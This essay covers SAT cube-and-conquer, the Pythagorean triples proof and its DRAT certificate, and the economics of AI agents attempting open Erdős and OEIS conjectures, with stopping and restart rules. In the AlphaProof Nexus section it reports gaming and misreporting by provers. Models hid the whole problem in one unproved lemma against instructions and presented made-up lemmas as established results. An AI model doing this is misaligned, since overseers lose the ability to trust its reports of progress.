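If every strategy in a portfolio fails, the problem may still have a solution that all of them missed. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) describes a search that ruled this out by proving that no solution exists. The search used about 35,000 hours of processor time and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked.

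### From 7,824 to 7,825

Three positive whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Before 2016, the best result was a colouring of the numbers up to 7,664, which left open whether all positive whole numbers could be coloured this way.

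Heule and colleagues proved that a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. This also settles the infinite question, because a colouring of all the numbers would include one of the first 7,825. Anyone can check a colouring up to 7,824 within a second. The impossibility result is much harder to check, because it rules out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

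The SAT formula has one variable per number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two clauses, one requiring a red number and the other a blue one. If a number belongs to only one triple, the formula can omit that triple, because the number can always take whichever colour is needed. Repeating this step reduced the formula from 6,494 variables to 3,745. Swapping red and blue turns any solution into another, so the team also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that appeared most often in the formula.

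The computation also showed why no valid colouring extends to 7,825. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot take either colour.

### Cube-and-conquer

Clause-learning solvers focus on recent conflicts. They work well when a short proof exists, but often do badly on very hard formulas. Cube-and-conquer therefore starts with a look-ahead solver, which splits the problem until the pieces have short proofs.

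The look-ahead solver sets a variable to true, works out which values that forces, and measures how much simpler the formula becomes. It then does the same with false and multiplies the two measurements. Multiplying ranks variables higher when they simplify both halves of the problem. Measurements of 10 and 10 give 100, while 19 and 1, which would leave one half almost as hard as the original, give 19. The solver splits on the variable with the highest product and repeats the process in each half. When a branch looks easy enough, the solver stops splitting it. The list of choices that led to that branch is a *cube*, and a clause-learning solver then searches for a solution consistent with those choices.

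Heule and colleagues split the Pythagorean problem into exactly a million cubes, each containing between 12 and 49 choices. Stopping every branch at the same depth usually works badly because some branches become easy much sooner than others, although a cutoff of 20 choices would also have given about a million cubes. They then split each cube again, producing billions of smaller ones. For each original cube, one clause-learning solver worked through the smaller cubes in turn and kept its learned clauses. The million subproblems needed no communication, so 800 processor cores could share them and finish in about two days. Splitting took 21,900 hours of processor time and solving took 13,200.

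Splitting can save work even on a single core. On five randomly chosen subproblems, cube-and-conquer took 108 to 228 seconds, including splitting. The clause-learning solver alone took 150 to 1,373 seconds and was slower on all five.

Splitting a problem into too few cubes can make it take longer to solve than not splitting it at all. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) varied the number of cubes for part of a related problem. With only a few cubes, the total time rose, apparently because some of the pieces were about as hard as the whole. With more cubes, it fell to a minimum at around 10,000, then rose again as the splitting itself took longer.

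### Estimating the cost from a sample

Because the cubes cover every possibility, solving them all has a definite total cost, which a random sample can estimate. If there are M subproblems and a sample of N takes an average time m with standard deviation s, then

total time ≈ M·m, with a standard error of M·s/√N.

For example, if a sample of 1,000 from a million subproblems takes two minutes each on average, the estimated total is about 33,000 hours. If the standard deviation is also two minutes, the standard error is about 3% of that total. The Luby sequence does not provide a way to make such an estimate.

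Heule and colleagues first estimated that the Pythagorean problem would take 300,000 core hours, or more than two weeks on 800 cores. They then adjusted the look-ahead solver's scoring by hand, which cut the time to 35,000 core hours. The first estimate was never checked against a full run of the original version, but it was good enough to justify the tuning. For the Schur problem, an estimate based on sampled subproblems came to many decades of processor time. Heule then designed a new scoring rule, and the computation took 14 years of processor time, or less than three days on a large cluster.

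Zaikin (2022), in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*, provides a better test of accuracy. A hash function turns a message into a short code. Zaikin tried to recover messages from their codes for weakened versions of MD4, an old hash function. For 16 problems, he estimated the total solving time from 1,000 sampled subproblems, then solved every subproblem. The actual time was 11% longer than the estimate on average and 30% longer at worst.

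All 16 estimates were too low. One likely reason is that Zaikin's program tried several ways of splitting each problem and kept the one with the lowest estimate, which favours lucky samples. Vampire's schedules had the same weakness. Another likely reason is that a sample often contains too few of the rare, slow subproblems. When Zaikin sampled only 100 subproblems, the estimates were several times too low.

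*Using Monte Carlo method for searching partitionings of hard variants of Boolean* gives the theory behind such estimates, which requires the subproblems' running times to have a finite mean and variance. Even when both are finite, a few extremely slow subproblems can make an estimate badly wrong. Zaikin reused one estimate for a closely related problem, which took 2.5 times as long as estimated. Its subproblems took 12 seconds on average, but one took more than 14 hours. The standard deviation was 421 seconds, so even a new sample of 1,000 subproblems would have had a standard error larger than the average.

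Zaikin obtained no estimate for the next harder version of MD4 because sampled subproblems reached the 5,000-second limit. This is a good reason not to start the full computation on the same computer, though it doesn't show that the problem is impossible.

### What a DRAT proof contains

A bug could make a solver wrongly report that no colouring exists, so Heule and colleagues had theirs output a proof in a standard format called DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology). The proof is a list of clauses to add to the formula. A line is correct if adding its clause cannot turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. The last line is the empty clause, which can never hold because it contains no conditions to satisfy. If every line is correct, the original formula has no solution.

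Schur's problem provides a small example. It asks for a colouring in which no sum a + b = c has a single colour, where a and b may be equal. With two colours, this is impossible for the numbers 1 to 5, and the proof has two lines:

1. 1 is not red
2. the empty clause

To check the first line, the checker assumes the opposite, that 1 is red. Since 1 + 1 = 2, 2 must be blue, and since 2 + 2 = 4, 4 must be red. Then 1 + 3 = 4 forces 3 to be blue, and 1 + 4 = 5 forces 5 to be blue. But 2 + 3 = 5, so 2, 3 and 5 can't all be blue. This contradiction proves the line, and the checker adds it to the formula. For the second line, 1 must be blue because of the first, and the same sums force the opposite colours until 2, 3 and 5 are all red, which is also a contradiction. The checker does all this without guessing, because each colour is forced by the ones before it.

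DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula. For example, the formula "a, or b" and "not a, or b" doesn't imply a, since a could be false and b true. The checker can still accept the new clause "a" if every solution with a false remains a solution when a becomes true. That change could make only the second clause false, since no other clause contains "not a". The checker therefore assumes that a and b are both false, which contradicts the first clause. So b is true whenever a is false, and the second clause stays true after the change. Solvers use such steps to justify simplifications like fixing the colour of 2,520. A proof can also delete clauses, which never removes a solution and makes checking faster.

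The full Pythagorean proof first justifies the simplifications, then shows that each of the million cubes has no solution, and finally shows that the cubes cover every colouring. Without the last part, a solution could lie in a cube the solver left out. Even after compression, the proof took up 14 terabytes, so the team published a 68-gigabyte description of the cubes instead. From this, anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in about 16,000.

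The checker tests every line of the proof, regardless of how the solver found it. A bug in the solver may make the proof fail, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false result. People still have to trust the checker and the program that turns the mathematical problem into clauses. For the Pythagorean problem, that program was 19 lines long. For Schur's problem with five colours, Heule checked the two-petabyte proof with a checker that had itself been formally proved correct. Preparing and checking the proof took 36 years of processor time, more than twice as long as solving the problem.

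Checking has since become more practical for large parallel searches. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces a formally verified checker that works while many solvers run and exchange clauses. It adds less than 20% to the running time compared with an unverified checker. But the size of certificates remains a problem. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues note that the largest ones at recent SAT competitions are approaching a terabyte, and that they grow exponentially in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

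### Certificates, timeouts and giving up

Solvers in the SAT Competition's tracks for unsatisfiable formulas have had to supply certificates since 2013, according to the competition's *Certified UNSAT*. The rule now applies to every solver in the Main track. Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a solver is disqualified if it gives a wrong answer or an incorrect certificate. A solver that can't settle a formula must answer "UNKNOWN".

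That answer covers both a solver that ran out of time and one that gave up. TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, a standard vocabulary for theorem provers' results, has separate labels for these, Timeout and GaveUp. The difference matters when deciding whether to spend more:

| Outcome | What it shows about the problem | Could more time help the same solver? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of impossibility | It has no solution | There is nothing left to find |
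| Timeout | This run did not settle it within the limit | Yes, but nobody knows how much it would take |
| Gave up | This method could not settle it | Usually not, so another method is needed |

A prover whose strategy omits some rules of inference may run out of formulas and stop even though a proof exists. Only the certificate shows that a problem has no solution.

A timeout can still leave useful partial results. If cube-and-conquer has refuted 900,000 of a million cubes, any solution must lie in the remaining 100,000. But those cubes may be the hardest, so the search could be far less than 90% complete.

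### Which questions allow a certificate

A search can prove that no solution exists when the possibilities are finite and a program can test them exactly. Examples include colouring problems, timetabling and checking whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within 50 steps. The proof may still be too large to produce. Heule thinks Schur's problem with six colours might be beyond any computational method.

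A finite search can also settle some infinite questions, but perhaps for only one of their possible answers. The Pythagorean search could settle the infinite question because colouring became impossible at a finite number. If a colouring of all the numbers had existed, the same method could not have proved it, just as checking groups one size at a time can't settle a question about all groups. Heule and colleagues conjecture that a limit exists for any number of colours. Checking each number of colours separately can't prove this either.

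A mathematical argument can rule out infinitely many possibilities. For example, a whole number's cube always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so the sum of three cubes never leaves a remainder of 4 or 5, however large the cubes are. In Lean, such an argument can become a formal disproof, which some benchmarks for AI agents accept as an answer.

Other research questions have no exact test. Heule and colleagues ask whether their theorem has a proof a person could read, but "readable" has no formal definition, so no program could certify that the answer is no. A program also couldn't certify that there is no better way to train a language model. An agent might test 50 methods and show that each performs worse than the current one, much as a solver refutes 50 cubes, but it couldn't complete the proof by showing that those 50 methods cover every possibility.

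## Open Erdős and OEIS conjectures: when to abandon a problem

The search for a Pythagorean colouring ended with a certificate that none exists, so there is no reason to try again. Few attempts on open conjectures end so conclusively. An agent usually works until its budget runs out, and its funder must then decide whether to pay for another attempt. Three campaigns from 2026 provide figures for that decision, because the researchers chose their problems in advance and counted the failures.

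The problems came from two collections. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom has been cataloguing on a website since 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 of them, 652 still unsolved. Some are central to whole fields, while others had attracted almost no attention. The second collection is the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), whose entries often include conjectures. An agent spent about $4 disproving one of these, which claimed that 150 numbers whose prime factors all end in the same digit lie at equal intervals of at most 2,025.

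All three campaigns stated their problems in Lean and let the agent prove either the conjecture or its negation. The agent could therefore resolve a false conjecture, but not one that is independent of Lean's axioms.

### AlphaProof Nexus and its 344 failures

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements in a public library of Lean conjectures. They stopped work on a problem after 3,000 episodes.

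In the simplest design, a language model works in episodes, editing a Lean file and getting error messages after each edit. It can leave a step unproved by writing the placeholder "sorry", and the search succeeds when no placeholders remain. If an episode ends with gaps, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from that file. Several copies work this way without communicating. A second design can also call AlphaProof, an earlier system for olympiad problems, to fill gaps. A third puts unfinished proofs in a shared pool, where other models rank them and the best become starting points. The campaign used the full design, which has both additions.

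It resolved 9 of the 353 Erdős statements, for a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures. The nine include parts and variants of problems, and a later review found that they unambiguously settled only four Erdős problems.

The researchers then ran all four designs on the nine statements, and the simplest design also resolved all nine. The full design was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder statements but about twice as expensive on most of the others. This comparison favours the full design, because it includes only statements that the full design had already resolved. The simplest design might have resolved some of the other 344.

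The figure of a few hundred dollars also excludes the cost of those 344 failures, as Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would have been about $11,800 per resolved statement.

The unfinished proofs were a poor guide to which problems deserved more money, because a proof with one gap left may be no closer to completion than an empty file. In a sample of failures, the highest-ranked files often depended on a single unproved lemma that restated the whole problem in a slightly different form. The model did this even when instructed not to. Other files relied on lemmas that the model had made up but described as established results.

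### The rising price of OEIS conjectures

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (August 2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models in a much simpler agent, whose tools were a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. With one attempt per conjecture and a cap of $50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a cap of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44. Adding a library of 476,000 mathematics papers or a more elaborate agent made no difference.

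Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 on average. If the other 345 attempts all reached the $50 cap, they cost $17,250, and the total cost including failures was about $127 per resolved conjecture.

The next resolution costs more still. Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by about ten percentage points. If S(x) is the share resolved by the time the agent has spent x dollars on each unresolved conjecture, the cost of one more resolution is roughly

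x · ln 10 · (1 − S(x)) / 0.1.

This comes to about $800 at the $50 cap, where S is 0.30, and about $2,600 at the $200 cap, where S is 0.44. Someone who values a resolution at $500 should therefore stop before $50, even though the average success costs only $10. As with the 1,000 invented problems, the price rises partly because the easy conjectures are resolved first.

Many of these conjectures may have little value. For 47% of them, the sequence's entry lists no links or references, and the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37%. Some of the Lean statements are also wrong. One conjecture says that a sequence matches another from a published figure, but its Lean version defines the second sequence in terms of the first. An agent proved the Lean version for about $3, but this did not prove the original conjecture.

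### Sixty-eight harder problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used problems of more certain value. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and apparent difficulty, and judged that a person who resolved any of them would have a paper worthy of a high-level journal. The oldest, problem 1, dates from 1931. It concerns sets like {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

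Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Four of them resolved nothing. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, for $218 and $247. With failures costing $300 each, that is about $20,000 for the whole run, or $10,000 per resolution. (An error in metering let the failed attempts run to about $550, but the score counts only successes that cost $300 or less.)

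The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and several versions of the agent. These are the results of all its attempts on the conjectures that it tried more than once, including the benchmark run:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
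| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five problems. The 14 successes account for less than $4,600, so about 98% of the money went to attempts that found nothing. The additional attempts were especially poor value, at more than $90,000 per new problem resolved, about nine times the benchmark's average. They resolved only two new problems, 548 and 571, because GPT-6 Astra had already disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, though for more than $300.

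### Repeated attempts as run-time data

GPT-6 Astra tried the same problems several times, so its results help separate luck from difficulty. If every attempt on every problem had the same chance of success, 14 successes in 192 attempts would put that chance at 7%. The probability that all 172 attempts on the 56 unsolved problems would fail would then be about one in 400,000. Most of the difference in results must therefore come from differences between the problems, which restarting an attempt can't change.

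Early restarts would have done harm on problem 126. Its four successes cost between $154 and $249, so a cap of $150 would have stopped all four attempts before they succeeded. If the hazard rate were constant, the lowest of four costs would make up this large a share of their total only about 2% of the time. More likely, any proof of this conjecture takes at least about $100 of work, after which the hazard rate rises. The costs for problem 74 are more spread out and fit a constant hazard rate reasonably well.

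After a brief inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

These costs also allow a rough check of the $300 cap. As with restarts, the expected cost per resolution is the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, here averaged over all 68 conjectures.

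| Cap per attempt | Expected resolutions from one attempt at each conjecture | Expected cost per resolution |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | $20,400 |
| $200 | 1.2 | $11,600 |
| $300 | 2.0 | $10,100 |
| $500 | 2.6 | $12,900 |

The $300 cap does best of the four, but these estimates rest on five problems and on attempts with differing setups. They also overstate how well the highest cap does, because the table includes only problems with at least one successful attempt. Problem 548 succeeded in one of three attempts, which is the lowest rate that a problem with three attempts could show in the table, even if its true chance of success were 5%.

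### The abandonment rule

Call a problem *within reach* if each attempt by a given agent, with a given cap, has a chance p of resolving it. Assume that the agent has no chance on any other problem. If r is the probability that a problem is within reach before anyone tries it, then after n failures that probability is

rₙ = r(1 − p)ⁿ / [r(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − r].

The numerator is the chance that the problem is within reach but all n attempts fail. The denominator adds the chance that it is out of reach, in which case failure is certain. Each failure multiplies the odds that the problem is within reach by 1 − p.

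The next attempt succeeds with probability rₙ·p. If a resolution is worth V and an attempt costs c, the attempt is worth buying when

rₙ · p · V > c.

The rule is to abandon the problem when the left side falls below c. Suppose r is 0.3, p is one third and an attempt costs $300.

| Failures so far | Chance that the problem is within reach | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Value needed to justify it |
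|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | $3,000 |
| 1 | 22% | 7.4% | $4,050 |
| 2 | 16% | 5.3% | $5,600 |
| 3 | 11% | 3.8% | $8,000 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.8% | $16,800 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.2% | $122,000 |

After three failures, another attempt makes sense only if a resolution is worth more than about $8,000.

An agent only needs to look one attempt ahead, because each failure makes the next attempt less promising. If the next attempt isn't worth the effort, no later one will be. This changes if attempts build on one another, since a failed attempt could then make the next one more likely to succeed.

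Very valuable problems justify surprisingly few extra attempts. With the same r, p and c, the rule allows 8 attempts if a resolution is worth $50,000, 10 if $100,000 and 20 if $5 million. The number grows only with the logarithm of the value, because each failure shrinks the odds by a constant factor.

### How good the inputs are

The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. The success rate of first attempts, r·p, depends heavily on who chose the problems. It was 30% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the OEIS conjectures and 3% for GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's selection. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a 1–2% success rate in a database of earlier AI attempts on Erdős problems, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. The 10% in the example is therefore too high for a difficult Erdős problem.

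The repeated attempts on Bloom's selection allow a better estimate of the chance that an unresolved problem is within GPT-6 Astra's reach. The estimate excludes problems 74 and 126, which the model resolved every time, and assumes a one-in-three chance per attempt on every other problem within its reach. Three attempts would then resolve about 70% of those problems. The model resolved three (1, 548 and 571), which suggests that about 4.3 are within reach and that 1.3 of them are still among the 56 unresolved problems. Each of the 56 then has about a 2% chance of being within reach, compared with 11% after three failures in the example. A $300 attempt on one of them would be worth buying only if a resolution were worth at least about $40,000.

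Even that is too low, because every success on those three problems cost at least $300. GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost about $1,100 on average, and at that price the value would have to be nearly $150,000.

A lower value of p makes the remaining problems look more promising. If each attempt had a 10% chance of resolving a problem within reach, three attempts would resolve only 27% of such problems, so about eight of the remaining 56 could still be resolved. The larger number of resolvable problems would more than offset the lower chance per attempt, and the necessary value would fall to about $76,000. Three resolved problems are too few to show which estimate is closer.

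In practice, p also varies between problems. Suppose that 15% of problems have a success chance of one third, another 15% have a chance of 3%, and the rest have none. After three failures, the next attempt has a 2.1% chance of success, lower than in the example. After ten, it has a 0.5% chance, twice as high as in the example, because most of the problems with a 3% chance are still unsolved. An agent should therefore give up sooner on problems of moderate value but continue longer on extremely valuable ones.

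The value of a resolution is the least certain input. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem, but they don't estimate what a resolution is worth. An owner who can't name a figure can still use the rule in reverse. In the example, a fourth attempt is justified only if a resolution is worth at least $8,000, and the owner can judge whether it is.

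### Choosing among many problems

A laboratory with a limited budget also has to compare problems. It can calculate the expected value per dollar of the next attempt on each,

rₙ · p · V / c,

and always choose the highest. Suppose that attempts cost $300 each and there are three problems:

- A is worth $30,000, with r = 0.3 and p = 1/3.
- B is worth $200,000, with r = 0.05 and p = 1/3.
- C is worth $2,000, with r = 0.9 and p = 1/2.

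| Failures so far on the problem | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

If every attempt fails, the laboratory alternates between A and B, with one extra turn for A, until each has had four attempts. It then makes its first attempt on C, even though C had the best chance of success from the beginning. When all attempts take the same effort and the problems are independent, no order has a higher expected value than always trying the problem with the highest figure, because a failure can only lower a problem's figure and a success removes the problem from the list.

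The economist Martin Weitzman published a well-known search rule in 1979 for a different situation, in which the searcher can keep only the best prize. Each option costs something to inspect, and the rule ranks options by the prize that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping with it and inspecting the option. For a single attempt with success chance q, cost c and value V, that prize is

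z = V − c/q.

The searcher inspects the options in order of z and stops after finding a prize larger than every remaining z. Suppose one problem is worth $20,000 with a 5% chance of success, and another is worth $10,000 with a 20% chance. At $300 per attempt, their z values are $14,000 and $8,500, so Weitzman's rule starts with the first. This order suits someone who needs just one striking theorem. A laboratory that can keep every result and wants as many valuable ones as possible should instead rank problems by expected value per dollar, which puts the second problem first, at $6.67 compared with $3.33.

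Weitzman's rule also assumes that one inspection reveals everything about an option. A failed attempt at a conjecture reveals much less, so the laboratory has to recalculate after each failure. Both rankings also assume that the problems are independent. Seven of Bloom's 68 problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think a single new insight could conceivably answer all seven, though this would surprise them. An attempt on one such problem could therefore be worth more than its own prize, and failures on several should lower the estimates for the rest.

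Both rankings are also sensitive to guesses about small chances of success. If B's prior were 0.02 instead of 0.05, its first attempt would offer 4.4 per dollar instead of 11.1, and the laboratory would try A three times before trying B. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance before the first attempt. Ranking also favours problems whose prospects someone has overestimated, much as Vampire's schedules favoured strategies with lucky measurements. Trying each problem once before concentrating on a few reduces the harm from these errors, but the cap on each attempt must be high enough for success to be possible. On Bloom's selection, a $100 cap would have stopped every successful attempt except two on problem 74.

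### Returning to abandoned problems

The probability rₙ applies to one agent with one cap, and a better agent can make it obsolete within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by 29 October 2026, the latest count available in late November. GPT-6 Astra had solved five of the 17 by the beginning of September. It had completed at least two attempts on all but seven of the other 63, so at least five of the 12 problems solved later were ones it had repeatedly failed to solve.

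Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result in that release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts had cost about as much, which suggests that a better system mattered more than a larger budget for each attempt.

The OEIS conjectures show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved at least 103 of the 448 that AlphaProof Nexus had left open three months earlier, at a similar cost per success. Some of the difference may come from faulty Lean statements, because the AlphaProof Nexus team checked its 44 results by hand and Adamczewski did not check the statements. Even very old problems can become solvable. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models settled the Riemann hypothesis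 on 20 November 2026.

Abandoning a problem should therefore mean putting it aside until something relevant changes. Suppose that a new model brings a share g of previously unreachable problems within reach. The probability then rises to

rₙ + (1 − rₙ) · g.

In the example, rₙ is 0.11 after three failures. If g is 0.1, the probability rises to 0.20, and the value needed to justify a $300 attempt falls from $8,000 to about $4,500. A laboratory can estimate g by running the new model on a random sample of its abandoned problems. To apply the formula, the laboratory also needs a record of which model failed on each problem, how often and under what cap.

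Growth in Lean's mathematical library can also let an agent solve a problem it couldn't solve before. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep result that the library lacked. An agent that found such an argument would probably exhaust a $300 budget long before finishing the Lean proof. Once someone adds the missing result, the same agent might succeed.

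It is worth checking whether someone else has solved a problem before returning to it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that the status of 111 Erdős problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of these solutions were years old and had only just been rediscovered or verified.

If a better model is on its way, waiting may be wiser than making an attempt that is worth its price today. Let W be the value today of leaving the problem for the next model. A success now earns V but gives up W, while a failure leaves W intact. An immediate attempt is therefore worth buying only if

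rₙ · p · (V − W) > c.

Suppose that a resolution is worth $10,000 and a $300 attempt has a 4% chance of success. The attempt's expected value is $400, so under the simple rule the owner should buy it. Now suppose that next year's model will have a 50% chance at the same price, and that the owner values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. W is then 0.9 × ($5,000 − $300), or $4,230, and the left side falls to $231. That is less than the $300 price, so the owner should wait. The case for waiting is weaker if other work depends on the result, or if the owner wants credit for it and a competitor might publish first.

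## Language-model provers and coding agents: continue or start again

The abandonment rule takes the cap on each attempt as given, so it doesn't determine how to divide a budget. For example, $900 could pay for one long attempt or three attempts of $300 each. In each attempt, what the model has already written influences what it writes next. Starting again therefore throws away useful progress, but it can also remove a mistake that is misleading the model. Experiments from 2026 give conflicting results about which effect is larger.

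### The loop in h1

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a simple prover that can work on one theorem for days. As in the simplest design of AlphaProof Nexus, a general-purpose language model edits a Lean file and gets error messages after each edit. In each turn, the model reasons and uses a tool to edit the file, search Lean's library or test a fragment of a proof. A round ends when the model submits the file or reaches a turn limit.

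A separate program then checks that the file proves the original statement, with no gaps or extra axioms. If the check fails, a language model summarizes the round's transcript, listing verified progress, useful lemmas and lessons from failed ideas. The next round starts from the current file and this summary. The loop continues until the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out. One successful attempt went through 1,123 summaries, and another took 95 hours.

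The model can't end an attempt by giving up, which matters because extra time helps only if the agent uses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, solved 73 of 100 advanced algebra problems with h1's instructions and Lean tools, while h1 solved 83 with the same model. On one problem, Claude Code submitted an unchanged file 170 times, while h1 edited its file after each of 17 rejections and succeeded. Instructions also matter, since on six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including not to give up just because a problem is open, did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

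### One long attempt or three

Moalla and colleagues made 16 attempts at each of those six problems from the AlphaProof Nexus campaign, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. h1 solved five of them at least once. On these five, a single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, and the average spending was $138, including failed attempts. Doing at least as well with three parallel attempts, all stopped when one found a proof, cost $202.

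Running attempts side by side can also save money. Moalla and colleagues give an invented example in which an attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding after $1 and a 10% chance of succeeding after $100, and otherwise fails after $100. One attempt costs $20.80 on average and succeeds 90% of the time. Two attempts run side by side cost an average of $9.92 in total, because a quick success usually ends both, and at least one succeeds 99% of the time.

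With a constant hazard rate, the two arrangements would do equally well. The higher cost of three attempts suggests that the rate on these problems rises at first, as it apparently did for GPT-6 Astra on problem 126. If so, each new attempt has to repeat the same groundwork. But the comparison covers only five problems and is reported without error bars.

At larger budgets, several attempts did better than one. Three attempts eventually succeeded about 96% of the time and ten always did, while single attempts never got beyond 82.5%. This is partly because Moalla and colleagues stopped some attempts when further spending became unreasonable, and nobody knows what longer ones would have achieved. The best way to divide the money also varied between problems and budgets. On problem 152, ten attempts did best at a total of $483, solving it 87.5% of the time, but at $535 six attempts did better,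 solving it 94.2% of the time.

The agent could solve all five problems, so these results don't show how long to persist with a problem it may be unable to solve. On the sixth, problem 125, all 16 attempts ended because Lean repeatedly timed out, although the full version of AlphaProof Nexus solved the problem in half of its attempts. Starting again didn't help because every new attempt ran into the same fault.

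Changing the method or the model can help when longer or repeated attempts don't. h1 failed 11 times to prove a theorem about groups with Claude Opus 4.7. Those attempts cost $6,000 and took 255 hours in total. Another prover, which splits a theorem into smaller parts, proved it with the same model in just over three hours. h1 later succeeded with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Summaries as warm restarts

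On a warm restart, a SAT solver erases its current assignment but keeps its learned clauses. Similarly, h1 erases the transcript after each round but keeps the Lean file and the summary. The summary is less reliable than a learned clause, which always follows from the formula. Lean checks the lemmas in the file, but nothing checks the summary, so a mistaken conclusion can carry over into the next round.

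The number of turns between summaries therefore acts as the restart interval. Moalla and colleagues tested several intervals on 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and on the 100 algebra problems. They used Gemini 3 Flash for the Putnam problems, with a cap of $20 per problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the algebra problems, with a cap of $50 per problem.

| Maximum turns between summaries | Putnam problems solved | Algebra problems solved |
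|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

h1 cost about twice as much per solved problem with a summary after every turn as it did with ten turns between summaries. Model providers typically charge a tenth of the normal price for text that the model has recently read, and each new summary loses most of that discount. With up to 200 turns between summaries, 86% of the input was eligible for the discount, but h1 solved fewer problems. Moalla and colleagues link this to "context rot", in which a model performs worse as its input gets longer. They ran each setting only once, but the same pattern appeared with two models on two sets of problems.

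Another experiment tested the value of the summaries. On 672 Putnam problems, h1 using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 with summaries and 554 without. Solving 554 cost an average of $0.69 per problem with summaries and $1.96 without.

Keeping the proof file probably helps as well. AxProverBase, another simple prover, also passes on lessons from earlier rounds, but it writes each proof from scratch instead of editing the old one. With Gemini 3 Flash and the same $20 cap, it solved 18 of the 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69 with its full set of tools. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, the two programs called the model about equally often, but AxProverBase produced almost ten times as much text. Invalid library imports also contributed to the gap. They stopped 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, and h1's setup rules them out.

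Coding agents also benefit from keeping earlier work. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which stops coding runs that seem likely to fail. Restarting with the code edits from the stopped run raised the share of resolved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

### Cutting out an early mistake

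Keeping earlier work is harmful if that work contains a serious mistake. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined how four open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, went wrong on hard mathematics problems. Another language model, acting as a judge, read their reasoning and looked for the earliest wrong assumption or unjustified step that had misled everything after it. In 89% of 484 wrong answers, the judge found such a mistake that was never corrected. This figure may be too high, because the judge was told to identify "exactly one trap", although it was also allowed to report none.

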